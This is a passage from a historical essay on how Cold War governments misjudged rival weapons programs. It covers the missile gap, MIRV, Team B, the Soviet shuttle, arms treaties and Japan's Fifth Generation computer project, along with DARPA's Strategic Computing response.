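The U-2 photographed the Soviet ICBM test range in August 1957 and gave analysts a good idea of what a launch site looked like. But it could cover only narrow strips of a vast country, and Eisenhower, worried about provoking Moscow, halted the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 whose pilot was on his way to photograph Plesetsk and Yur'ya, two suspected missile sites that later proved to be real.

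Finding one missile base would have proved that the Soviets had deployed some missiles, but ruling out hundreds more required searching almost everywhere. The Corona satellites made this possible. The first successful camera flight, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined, although the pictures were less sharp. Over the next year, analysts used Corona photographs to rule out many suspected sites and identify a few real ones.

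In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told his British and American handlers that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the ICBM force barely existed. This helped explain why reconnaissance photographs were not showing the expected missiles. He also warned that the Soviets would eventually have many. Neither claim could be checked quickly, and the June 1961 estimate still left open the possibility that the missiles might be there but well hidden.

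By September the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Their new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), lowered the figure for the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, maintaining that the Soviets already had about 50 in mid-1961 and would have about 250 by mid-1963.

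According to the same estimate, the number was low probably because the first Soviet ICBM, though powerful and reliable, was too cumbersome to deploy widely. Its supercooled fuel could not be stored in the missile for long, and each launch site needed a huge amount of equipment. The agencies now believed that in about 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and to press ahead with a smaller successor. Much of the argument in Washington had therefore been about the production rate of a missile that Moscow had already decided not to build in quantity. The Americans had been right that the Soviets could build an ICBM, but had not asked carefully enough whether this one was worth having in large numbers.

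### The nuclear-powered bomber

A smaller scare in the same years did concern a weapon that might not be feasible. In December 1958 the trade magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviets were flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber. They had no such aircraft, and the story was apparently based on an ordinary jet, the Myasishchev M-50. The United States had been trying to build its own nuclear aircraft since 1946. A reactor could in principle keep a bomber in the air for days, but the shielding to protect the crew was extremely heavy.

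The report gave the American program's supporters in Congress a new argument for getting an aircraft into the air quickly. Eisenhower said there was no reliable evidence for the report and did not order a crash effort, but the work went on until Kennedy cancelled it in March 1961. By then it had cost about $1 billion, and no American aircraft had flown on nuclear power. The rival's imaginary success still had a demonstration effect, because people took it as a sign that their own engineering problem could be solved.

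### Minuteman and the missiles in Cuba

The Soviet ICBM test and Sputnik led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. One of the main ones was Minuteman, a small solid-fuel ICBM that could be kept in an underground silo and launched within minutes. According to Weapons and Warfare, Kennedy learned at the start of September 1961 that the June estimate of 50 to 100 operational Soviet missiles was probably too high. The build-up continued even after the missile gap was disproved, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen.

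McNamara defended this in a 1967 speech. He argued that the Americans had built more than they turned out to need because in 1961 they could not be sure how many missiles the Soviets would build and had to allow for a large force. The estimate of September 1961 partly supports his argument. It still stated that Moscow wanted several hundred ICBMs and could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from 1963. But it also stated that satellites would detect the construction needed for such a program, so the government could have kept the option of a larger force and waited for signs of Soviet building. Uncertainty alone does not explain why it settled on 1,000 missiles. The Air Force had hoped for several thousand, so 1,000 could seem restrained by comparison.

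Some of the money was well spent however many missiles the Soviets had, because it made a surprise attack less attractive. The Air Force dispersed its bombers and kept some of them in the air, and the Navy put missiles on submarines that an enemy could not easily find.

By 1962 there was a missile gap in America's favor. Later analysis found that the Soviets had 38 ICBM launchers in the middle of that year, while the United States had well over a hundred by October. The Soviets could no longer bluff, because McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, had publicly described American superiority in October 1961. Khrushchev then sent medium-range missiles to Cuba. In late 1960 the Air Force had predicted that within 24 months Moscow might use a missile advantage to force an American retreat. As Garthoff points out, the crisis that came arose from Soviet weakness, and the Soviets backed down.

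The imbalance explains well why the Soviets used shorter-range missiles, but less well why they chose Cuba and why they acted when they did. They had very few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, but hundreds of shorter-range ones that could reach it from Cuba. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba's communist government from an American invasion, and he resented the American missiles in Turkey. Historians still disagree about how much each motive mattered.

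The missile-gap scare was only partly responsible for the imbalance. The American missiles in service in 1962 were mostly Atlas and Titan, which the United States had begun developing before Sputnik. The first Minutemen became operational only during the Cuban missile crisis, months after Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba, so only the prospect of their deployment could have influenced him. The scare probably made Soviet inferiority worse and more visible, but the Soviets would have been behind in 1962 even without it.

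### Why the estimates were too high

Prudence is the most charitable explanation for the overestimates, but it can't be the only one. Garthoff, who worked on the estimates, recalls the reasoning that underestimating the Soviets could bring disaster, while overestimating them would only mean buying too much insurance. That reasoning should have made all the estimates too high, but the agencies underestimated some Soviet forces. They expected about 700 medium bombers, and by 1960 there were more than twice as many. In 1960 they expected 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, and the Soviets ended up with 709.

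Service interests explain why the Air Force's estimates were the highest and the Army's and Navy's the lowest, but not why all the estimates were too high. The CIA had no missile budget to defend, yet in August 1960 it projected more than four times as many Soviet ICBM launchers for mid-1963 as there turned out to be. Even the Army and Navy projected twice the actual number.

A third explanation is psychological. The political scientist Jonathan Renshon used the missile gap as a case study of biased overestimation in 2009, and a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also attributes the error to cognitive and cultural biases. Mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival shares one's own priorities, best fits the pattern of errors. American planners cared most about weapons that could cross oceans, so they expected the Soviets to build those first. Soviet planners gave priority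 to weapons that could hit the American bombers and missiles based in Europe. This explains why American forecasts were too high for ICBMs and too low for shorter-range weapons.

British analysts had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans but estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately, which suggests that the American error lay largely in the assumptions. However, the British did poorly on medium-range missiles, which threatened Britain far more directly. Most likely, shared assumptions about Soviet aims raised all the American ICBM estimates, and the interests of the individual armed services then made them diverge. Worst-case reasoning made the higher estimates seem responsible.

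Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, drew a different lesson from the record. In a 1959 article, he had argued that the American bomber force was dangerously vulnerable to surprise attack. RAND's analysts tested this conclusion against attacks by only 150 or 250 Soviet missiles. They thought these numbers were cautious because they relied on Air Force figures and did not know that some agencies expected just 50. But in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Wohlstetter compared later American forecasts with actual Soviet deployments and found that from the early 1960s the forecasts had usually been too low.

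The numbers support Wohlstetter on this. In June 1961 the Air Force predicted that the Soviets would have 1,450 ICBMs by 1966. The Soviet force had leveled off at 209 launchers by 1965, but it grew again later in the decade and reached 1,450 in 1971. The earlier estimates were still a problem, because a forecast that is five years early can lead a government to build the wrong things. But the later growth shows that American analysts did not exaggerate consistently enough for readers to correct for it by discounting every estimate. The Soviet build-up may have been partly a response to the American one. Garthoff complains that the estimators almost never considered this possibility, and treated Soviet plans as fixed when American policy could change them.

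## 1962 to 1977: MIRV, Team B, the Soviet shuttle and two treaties

American analysts had misjudged the missile gap largely because they assumed that the Soviets shared American priorities. Over the next fifteen years, analysts in both countries made a related mistake. When the rival spent heavily on something that seemed pointless, they concluded that it must have a hidden purpose or be a hidden success, and gave too little weight to the possibility that the rival was wasting its money.

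### The Tallinn line

By the mid-1960s American intelligence had found two new Soviet defensive systems. One, around Moscow, was clearly an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, built to shoot down incoming warheads. The other, which analysts called the Tallinn line after the Estonian capital, ran across the northwestern approaches to the Soviet Union. CIA's *NIE 11-3-65* (1965) judged that the Soviets were probably deploying long-range anti-aircraft missiles there, but a year later the agencies were still arguing about it.

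In late 1966, the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* set out the evidence on whether the Tallinn line was meant to stop bombers or missiles. The layout of the sites, their equipment and their rather weak radars all pointed to air defense. But the system would have worked best against fast, high-flying bombers like the B-70, which the United States had decided not to put into production. It could do nothing against low-flying B-52s, and American crews planned to attack at low altitude. Some analysts therefore concluded that the line must have at least some ability to stop missiles. Nobody in Washington knew much about the interceptor missile.

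This argument assumes that Soviet planners were spending their money sensibly, which a footnote in the same memorandum gives reason to doubt. The Soviets had outspent the United States on defense against bombers for more than a decade, and American commanders still expected about 85 percent of their bombers to get through.

*Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (1968), an estimate since published by the State Department, offers a more mundane explanation. The Soviets tended to deploy defenses early, with whatever technology they had, so some were always out of date. According to the estimate, there were about 60 Tallinn complexes, and they were unlikely to be able to stop missiles, although the evidence did not rule it out. The intelligence chiefs of the Army and the Air Force recorded their own views in a footnote. The CIA's *Soviet Ballistic Missile Defense* (October 1982) still included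 anti-aircraft missiles in its survey of systems that might intercept warheads.

### Several warheads on one missile

The United States responded to Soviet missile defenses with the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, or MIRV. A missile with MIRVs carries a small maneuvering platform that releases its warheads one at a time, changing course slightly between releases so that each warhead falls on a different target.

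MIRVs can exhaust a defense cheaply. The Soviets planned 96 launchers around Moscow. If every interceptor hit its target and no launcher could reload in time, an attacker with one warhead per missile would need 97 missiles to get one warhead through. With three warheads per missile, it would need 33. Decoys are cheaper still, but a good radar may be able to tell them from warheads. The physicist Richard Garwin later explained that MIRVs carried no such risk, because every object was a real warhead.

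McNamara admitted that American knowledge of Soviet missile defenses was sketchy, but told Johnson that the United States had to plan as if the Soviets would have some sort of ABM system around their major cities by the early 1970s. He listed MIRVs for the Minuteman III and faster work on Poseidon, a new submarine missile, as hedges. The Tallinn line does not seem to have required them. In his other draft memorandum of 1966, on the size of American forces, McNamara calculated that the missiles already planned, with their decoys, would be enough even if the Tallinn sites could intercept warheads. He wanted the hedges in case the Soviets built both a nationwide defense and accurate MIRVs, a much larger threat that he thought possible but unlikely.

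The large defense never appeared, and by 1968 the Soviets had cut back even the Moscow system. *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study*, from May 1969, argued that Washington had little need for intelligence about Soviet missile defense because it had already built or planned enough weapons to overwhelm a far larger defense than analysts expected.

### Whether MIRV would have come anyway

The Tallinn line cannot have been the origin of MIRV. *MIRV* (Ruchonnet, 1976), a history written at the Livermore weapons laboratory, dates the concept to 1962 and the authorization of development to 1965. *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study from the 1980s, quotes John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, telling the Senate that planners in 1961 and 1962 had found more targets than they had Minuteman missiles. Splitting each missile's payload solved that problem. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird likewise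 testified in 1969 that MIRV funding began before anyone knew about the Moscow system.

Laird's point is weaker than it sounds, because the United States had expected some kind of Soviet missile defense since the late 1950s, as Ruchonnet shows. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* reports that in 1961 the president's science advisers worried that American missiles might not reliably get through after 1963. By 1969, an official who wanted MIRV also had a reason to play down its connection to the Soviet defense, because that defense was turning out to be small.

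Herbert York, a physicist who had run Pentagon research before Foster, argued in 1972 that nobody could have stopped MIRV. Several lines of work were leading to it, including a way of launching multiple satellites from one rocket. If officials had blocked one, York thought, engineers would have followed another, and the United States would still have had MIRVs at the start of the 1970s.

*The Origin of MIRV* replies that York confuses developing a weapon with deciding to deploy it. The Soviets had demonstrated a similar technique in their early Venus probes but did not go on to build MIRVs from it. American officials chose MIRV because they wanted it, and could have chosen otherwise.

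That is a good argument against the claim that technology drives itself, but it supports York's conclusion that MIRV was coming. If officials wanted more warheads to cover more targets, they would have wanted them even without any Soviet defenses. The best evidence against York's conclusion is that the Joint Chiefs of Staff at first preferred single large warheads, and civilians such as McNamara's deputy Harold Brown reportedly had to change their minds. The United States would probably have developed MIRV without the Soviet defenses, though perhaps later or in smaller numbers, but the defenses provided a respectable argument for it.

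MIRV also let McNamara refuse the military's requests for more than 1,000 Minutemen, because each missile would cover more targets, and it helped him show that an American missile defense would be futile. The ABM Treaty of 1972 removed the threat of a large Soviet defense, but the other reasons for MIRV remained. Garwin recalls that Washington never seriously considered giving MIRV up, and that it argued the Soviets would not agree to a ban when only the Americans had tested it.

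### Why MIRV made a first strike more tempting

*The Origin of MIRV* cites a calculation that a small but accurate warhead would have a 62 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo. If two rivals each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and each missile carries one such warhead, an attacker that fires all 1,000 destroys only 620. The attacker then has no missiles left, while its victim has 380.

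Now suppose that each missile carries three warheads. The attacker can aim one warhead at nearly every silo by firing only 333 missiles. It again destroys about 620 missiles, but it has 667 left and the defender has 380. In a crisis, each side would know that whoever fired first would come out ahead in land-based missiles. Submarines and bombers limited the danger, because enough of them would survive to retaliate.

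McNamara calculated that, in the worst case he could plausibly imagine, Soviet MIRVs would reduce the number of Minuteman missiles able to survive an attack from 710 in 1970 to 90 in 1974. The Soviets first deployed a missile with MIRVs in 1974 and were soon adding about 500 warheads a year to their ICBM force, according to *The window of vulnerability that wasn't* (2008).

Long before then, the fear of Soviet MIRVs had become an argument for an American missile defense. President Nixon told reporters that warheads from a test of the large Soviet SS-9 had landed in a pattern matching the layout of Minuteman silos. Time's *Busload of Megatons* reports that the White House wanted to respond with its own ABM system, Safeguard, although Laird said that the Soviets could not yet launch MIRVs. The United States had earlier turned to building MIRVs because it feared a Soviet missile defense.

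### Team B and the missing submarine detector

In 1976 the head of the CIA let Team B, a panel of outsiders led by the historian Richard Pipes, review the evidence behind the official estimates of Soviet forces. Its report, which the CIA later released as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that the panel's members were chosen because they took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did, and that they had at most twelve weeks.

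Team B's main complaint was that American analysts were mirror-imaging, meaning that they regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide and assumed Soviet leaders did too. The complaint was partly fair, and estimates of Soviet ICBMs had been too low for much of the 1960s. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B's report with changing how the CIA judged the Soviet threat. But Team B said it set out to describe what the Soviets wanted "without trying to assess their chances of success", which left feasibility unexamined.

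That was a serious omission in the case of submarines. American missile submarines were the part of the nuclear force most likely to survive an attack, because the Soviets could not find them. The usual way to find a submarine is to listen for it. The Soviets were poor at this and had put a lot of work into other methods, such as detecting a submarine's wake. American intelligence had found no sign that they had deployed a working system. Team B found the absence of one hard to understand after so much effort, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret.

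A numerical example makes the flaw easier to see. Suppose an analyst starts with the beliefs in the middle column, and then a thorough search finds nothing.

| Possibility | Before the search | After finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A working system that a search would find | 50% | 0% |
| A working system too well hidden to find | 10% | 20% |
| No working system | 40% | 80% |

The chance of a hidden system has doubled, so Team B's suspicion had some basis. But a submarine crew cares about the chance that the Soviets have any working system, and that has dropped from 60 to 20 percent. Team B noticed that a hidden system had become more likely, but gave too little weight to the possibility that no working system existed, which had also become more likely and was more likely to begin with. Heavy spending on research is a reason to start with a higher estimate of success, but it doesn't make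 a failure to find the system further evidence that it exists.

Silence can be evidence of a secret program if it would be surprising without one, as the absence of fission papers was to Flerov in 1942. Suppose that Soviet scientists had published regularly on submarine wakes and then abruptly stopped while their budgets kept growing. If success would cause such a silence nine times in ten and failure two times in ten, an analyst who had put the chance of a secret system at 10 percent should raise it to 33 percent. Team B had no comparable change to cite.

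Team B reasoned similarly about the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber that the CIA thought was mainly for use against Europe and China. The Soviets were also building the Fencer, a smaller aircraft better suited to many of the European targets. Team B thought the two together would be more aircraft than those targets required, so the Backfire might well be meant for attacks on the United States too. It acknowledged that the Soviets had few tanker aircraft and had little practice in the refueling that such attacks would need.

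The Soviets did have a wake detector. GeoGarage (2017) describes SOKS, which the Soviets fitted to their attack submarines, and quotes a 1974 American intelligence report according to which no such method was likely to work at long range. A declassified CIA study described in Hackaday's *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020) concluded that the best Soviet hope was to find a submarine and then follow it. A wake detector could help with following a submarine, but it would not let the Soviets find the whole American fleet at once, which a first strike would require. Doubts about a breakthrough persisted for years, and Congress later bought a cheap hedge by paying around $10 million for further study.

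### The Soviet shuttle

NASA justified the Space Shuttle as a way to cut the cost of reaching orbit, perhaps tenfold, with 60 flights a year. This puzzled Soviet analysts. Yuri Mozzhorin, who ran the leading Soviet space research institute, explained why in an interview quoted in The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)*. American rockets had been putting less than 150 tons a year into orbit and bringing nothing back, but the Shuttle was supposed to take up 1,770 tons a year and bring down 820. Nobody could say what all that cargo would be, and his institute calculated that the Shuttle would not save money.

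The Space Review's *Target Moscow* describes a similar calculation by two mathematicians at another institute, Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze. NASA expected the Shuttle to launch cargo for $350 to $500 per kilogram, but the Saturn V rocket already did so for about $500. About two-thirds of the mass the Shuttle put into orbit would be the Shuttle itself, so a disposable rocket of the same size could carry about three times as much cargo.

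These calculations were basically right. The Shuttle flew about 135 times in thirty years, or fewer than five times a year, and it never made spaceflight cheap. But Soviet analysts wrongly assumed that the false economic case was a cover story. Mozzhorin's institute concluded that the Shuttle was for testing laser and particle-beam weapons in orbit and bringing them back for adjustment. Okhotsimsky and Sikharulidze concluded that it could dive into the atmosphere, drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow and fly back to California. They did not explain how it would release the bomb when its cargo doors were on top and could not open during reentry. According to The Space Review, the economic case was false because NASA was fooling itself about the costs.

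The Soviet suspicion had some basis. The Pentagon, which was to be an important customer, had insisted that the Shuttle be able to glide far enough sideways to land back in California after a single orbit. A senior Pentagon official warned in 1978 that some Shuttle launches would look to Soviet radars like a missile attack.

In June 1974 six Soviet institutes reported that a Soviet shuttle would make little economic sense. The leadership ordered one anyway, in a decree of 17 February 1976. The decree's first stated aim was to counteract the other side's military use of space, and it specified cargo capacities close to the American shuttle's. Many Soviet veterans later claimed that the bombing study had persuaded Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, but its earliest version dates from nine days after the decree, so at most it strengthened a decision already made.

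The result, Buran, took up a large share of the Soviet space budget for more than a decade. It made one short uncrewed flight, in November 1988, and the program ended in the early 1990s. Its rocket, Energia, was used only one other time, to launch a test model of the Skif laser satellite in 1987.

Copying the Shuttle made some sense because the Soviets did not know what it was for, and so could not design a specific countermeasure. A vehicle with the same capacity would at least let them do whatever the Americans turned out to be doing. But copying it was very expensive, and the Soviets probably had time to wait. The Shuttle did not fly until 1981, and the California launch site that worried them most was due to open several years after the one in Florida. A limited research program would have kept the option open while they waited to see whether the Shuttle could really fly 60 times a year.

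### The ABM Treaty

By the late 1960s both superpowers were building missile defenses they did not much trust. McNamara's doubts were partly technical. Computers would have to tell warheads from decoys and manage a battle nobody could rehearse, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could blind the radars. In 1959 the Army had proposed a system that would have cost at least $13 billion. If the United States had built it, most of it would have had to be torn out almost before it was finished.

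His larger objection was that the Soviets could cancel out a defense that worked. The table gives his estimates of American deaths in a Soviet first strike in 1976.

| American defense | Initial cost | Deaths if the Soviets do not respond | Deaths if they add mobile missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 million | – |
| 25 cities | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 90 million |
| 50 cities | $19.4 billion | 10 million | 75 million |

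The Soviets would need only 200 extra missiles to respond to the smaller defense. McNamara expected either defense to cost 50 to 100 percent more than estimated. He recommended against defending cities from the Soviets, and instead favored talks and a light defense against China.

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. Its main terms were these:

- Neither country could build a defense of its whole territory. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A protocol of 1974 cut this to one site.
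- Neither could develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.
- Neither could give anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop strategic missiles, or test them for that purpose. This rule addressed the worry about the Tallinn line.
- Each would check the other's compliance with its own satellites and other technical means, and would not interfere with the other side's.
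- Either could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests.

Doubt about feasibility made a treaty easier to reach, because neither government was giving up something it expected to protect its people. But if both had been certain that missile defense was hopeless, neither would have needed a treaty. Each also worried that the other's defense might work better than its own. Team B's report suggests that Soviet leaders signed because they expected American technology to win a race in missile defense. According to the American estimate of 1968, they were also worried about the effect of military spending on economic growth. Both sides had a system they could limit in exchange for limits on the other's, and the big radars that any serious defense needed took years to build and were easy to see from space.

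The ABM Treaty did not limit MIRVs, which were the biggest problem. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but not the number of warheads, so both countries kept adding MIRVs. The treaty also left room for argument about defenses based on new physical principles, such as lasers, which became a central dispute in the arms talks of the 1980s.

### The ban on environmental warfare

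The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to ban environmental weapons, which hardly existed. American aircraft had seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam from 1967 to 1972 to try to wash out enemy supply routes, but the results were hard to measure. Larger ideas, such as setting off earthquakes or steering ocean currents, were speculative. In July 1972 the US government renounced the hostile use of climate modification, even if it later proved feasible, according to FAS's *Environmental Modification Convention*.

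The two countries led the negotiation of a treaty, usually called ENMOD, which opened for signature in May 1977. The US Senate approved it by 98 votes to 0. According to ICRC (2026), the treaty bans the manipulation of natural processes only when the use is hostile, causes destruction, damage or injury to another member state, and has "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects.

The negotiators defined those last words in separate understandings. Widespread effects cover several hundred square kilometers, long-lasting ones persist for months or about a season, and severe ones seriously disrupt or harm human life or resources. According to UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, these understandings are part of the negotiating record, not the treaty text. Some governments later tried to clarify the threshold or remove it.

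ENMOD was easy to agree on because the parties gave up so little by signing it. No armed service had a large stock of weather weapons it wanted to keep, no factories depended on making them, and neither side thought it was ahead. The treaty's high threshold also let the parties keep smaller techniques that might be useful, such as seeding clouds over a single road for a few days.

The same features make it a weak treaty. It bans hostile use but not research or possession, so a state could develop a technique for peaceful purposes and keep it. It requires no routine inspections. A member that suspects a violation can ask for a committee of experts or complain to the UN Security Council, where the great powers have vetoes. No state is known to have attacked another by environmental means on the scale the treaty forbids, but since nobody has shown how to do it, that is little evidence that the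 treaty works.

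## 1982 to 1993: Japan's Fifth Generation computers and the American answer

American officials were first alarmed by a rival's computing program in the early 1960s, when some came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon run its entire economy by computer. Twenty years later, a Japanese project to build intelligent machines caused greater alarm and a much more expensive response. Neither program achieved what outsiders feared, but the response to the Japanese one paid for much useful research.

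### The Soviet cybernetics scare

Cybernetics, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in 1948, is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the Soviet Union the word came to cover almost anything done with computers. Soviet supporters of cybernetics wanted to link regional computer centers into a national network that would collect economic data and help planners manage the whole economy. The Communist Party's program of 1961 gave cybernetics a prominent place, and the popular press called computers "machines of communism", according to Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009).

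The CIA set up a special branch to study the threat. Its head, John J. Ford, was briefing Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other officials at McNamara's house on 15 October 1962 when news of the Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Five days later, during the crisis, the presidential aide Arthur Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy about cybernetics. He warned that the Soviets might have whole industries run by self-teaching computers by 1970, and that if America went on neglecting the field, "we are finished".

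President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare the two countries' efforts, and Wiesner's panel was unimpressed. The economist Kenneth Arrow noted that the Soviets were collecting a lot of data but that nobody had worked out how to use it well. He doubted the network's effect, so his objection would have applied even if the Soviets had built one. When Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964, the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

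The Soviets never built the network. Computerized planning threatened the power of officials who made economic decisions by hand, and they delayed the project with repeated reviews and reorganizations. The Defense Ministry refused to share its own network. The Moscow institute that was supposed to develop the idea got its first computer in 1967 and had to install it in a local high school. Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* describes numerous attempts between 1959 and 1989, all of which failed.

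CIA analysts had mistaken the hopes of Soviet enthusiasts for government policy. They also measured progress poorly, by counting computer centers. The CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) records more than 100 new centers in a single year, some of which might join the network. But a Soviet computer center rarely had more than one machine, and according to Baltic Worlds, none was connected to a network. The analysts did recognize that the network was at an early stage. In another report, on Soviet artificial intelligence research, the CIA conceded that nobody could yet evaluate the field's potential, though machines that made better decisions would obviously suit a centrally planned state.

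Herbert Simon, an AI researcher who worked with Wiesner's panel, later joked that the panel had been too honest, and that American AI research could have had all the money it wanted if the panel had called the Soviet program dangerous. From 1963, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, later renamed DARPA, funded the field generously anyway. Baltic Worlds suggests that this funding was connected to the scare, but the evidence is mostly timing and the friendships between panel members and J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the agency's computing office. Licklider already wanted people and computers to work together before the scare, which probably did no more than help him.

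### What Japan set out to build

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) unveiled its Fifth Generation project in the autumn of 1981 and launched it in 1982. Engineers had named earlier generations of computers after their parts, such as vacuum tubes and transistors. The fifth was meant to stand out for its function, processing knowledge instead of data.

Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's leader, based it on logic programming, in which a programmer gives the computer facts and rules and lets it find the steps to an answer. For example, given the facts that Kyoto is in Japan and Japan is in Asia, and the rule that anything inside a place is also inside any place that contains it, the computer can infer that Kyoto is in Asia. A hard question might take millions of such inferences, but a computer with many processors could follow several lines of reasoning at once. The Japanese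 therefore planned a parallel inference machine with 1,000 processors, which was also supposed to talk and respond to spoken commands.

The plan looked credible because of Japan's recent record. Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips within about a decade and had taken the lead in cars, and many Americans gave MITI much of the credit. Early accounts described the project as a multibillion-dollar effort on the scale of the American moon landing. But success in memory chips was weak evidence that Japan could build intelligent machines, because the chip makers had made a known product better and more cheaply, and nobody yet knew how to make a computer with common sense.

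John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, described a visit to the Fifth Generation project's institute in Tokyo in a draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). The institute had about forty engineers and computer scientists, all under 35, on loan from Japanese companies for three years. McCarthy had little doubt that they could build parallel machines for logic programming, since that was straightforward engineering. He was not optimistic about the grander goals, because common-sense reasoning required discoveries "which cannot be scheduled in advance". He asked who at the institute was working on common sense and was told that no one was.

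He was right on both counts, and he needed no secret information. The Japanese held conferences and published a journal in English, and they welcomed foreign scientists. Americans had overestimated the Soviet missile force partly because they could not see it, but anyone interested could find out how small the Japanese institute was. The alarm grew anyway, because people disagreed about what the institute could achieve.

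### The alarm abroad

The best-known warning came from Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had led work on expert systems. These programs imitate a specialist's judgment by applying hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. *The Fifth Generation*, which he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published in 1983, argued that such software would dominate computing by the 1990s and that the United States would be in deep trouble if it did not organize a response.

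*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, describes how the argument was received in Washington. Other computer scientists called Feigenbaum "chicken little", but Congress took him seriously. He told a House committee that reasoning machines were inevitable, and suggested DARPA, which had long funded his research, as one of the institutions that could respond. In April 1983 a senior congressional aide, Anthony Battista, told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the $50 million Cooper wanted for the first year of a new computing program was too little.

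Cooper was much less worried than Congress. He and Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, had visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and heading in the wrong direction. Cooper nevertheless used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress and later said he had made the trip specifically to gather material for the argument.

The responses cost far more than the project that prompted them. The figures below are approximate. The European programs also had other motives, including European companies' weakness against American competitors.

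| Program | Funders | Money | Main aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | Japanese government | $400 million | Parallel inference machines, logic programming, natural language |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | DARPA | $1 billion | Machine intelligence for the armed forces |
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), from 1983 | American companies | $300 million over eight years | Chip packaging, software, computer architecture, computer-aided design |
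| Alvey, 1984–1990 | British government and companies | £350 million | Chips, software engineering, expert systems, human–computer interfaces |
| ESPRIT, first phase, 1984–1988 | European Community and companies | 1.5 billion ecus (the euro's forerunner) | Chips, software, advanced information processing, office and factory automation |

These governments and companies responded by copying Japan's organization of research as well as its aims. Nineteen American companies had joined MCC by the time it opened in September 1983, though IBM stayed out. Congress relaxed antitrust law the next year to protect such joint research. Britain considered Japan's invitation to take part in its program but set up Alvey instead.

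### What the programs achieved

In October 1989 the Japanese showed their work to American scientists at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989), the machine had 16 processors and could not talk, and a 64-processor version was too heavy to bring. The project's leaders acknowledged that they had not made the AI advances they originally expected, and Fuchi now described parallel processing as the main goal. The American experts were impressed by the work on parallel processing, and one of them thought the Japanese were ahead in fitting logic programming to parallel hardware.

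The largest machine eventually had 512 processors, but it had few potential customers because ordinary computers were getting faster and cheaper every year. According to a June 1992 New York Times story (reproduced by San José State University), the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced the technology that Japan's computer industry wanted.

DARPA's Strategic Computing program also fell well short of its announced aims. Its October 1983 plan listed three applications, one for each military service: a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle, a computerized assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The vehicle was to cross 50 kilometers of open country at up to 60 kilometers an hour. DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision system alone would need at least 10 billion instructions per second, about 250 times what existing computers could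 execute. The rest of the vehicle's reasoning would need an expert system that applied 7,000 rules a second, when existing ones applied 50 to 100.

Adding processors did not solve the problem, for a reason Kahn had explained in an earlier draft of the plan. Programmers can divide many numerical calculations among processors in advance, for example by assigning each processor one region of a weather forecast. They cannot divide a chain of reasoning this way, because the computer finds out which lines are worth pursuing only as it goes along and has to keep reassigning the work. DARPA did help companies build powerful parallel computers, but these were difficult to program and turned out to be most useful for scientific calculation. By the early 1990s, the agency had made scientific calculation its goal instead of machine intelligence.

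DARPA canceled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant, although parts of both proved useful. The two technologies that had seemed most promising, expert systems and computer vision, were the biggest disappointments. Researchers could write an expert system for a particular job but never built the general-purpose one that the plan required. Speech recognition and natural language met or exceeded their targets, and the navy received two working planning systems. Another planning program, DART, helped to organize military transport for the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART alone justified everything the program had spent on AI, but they give no figures, and research agencies have an interest in making such claims.

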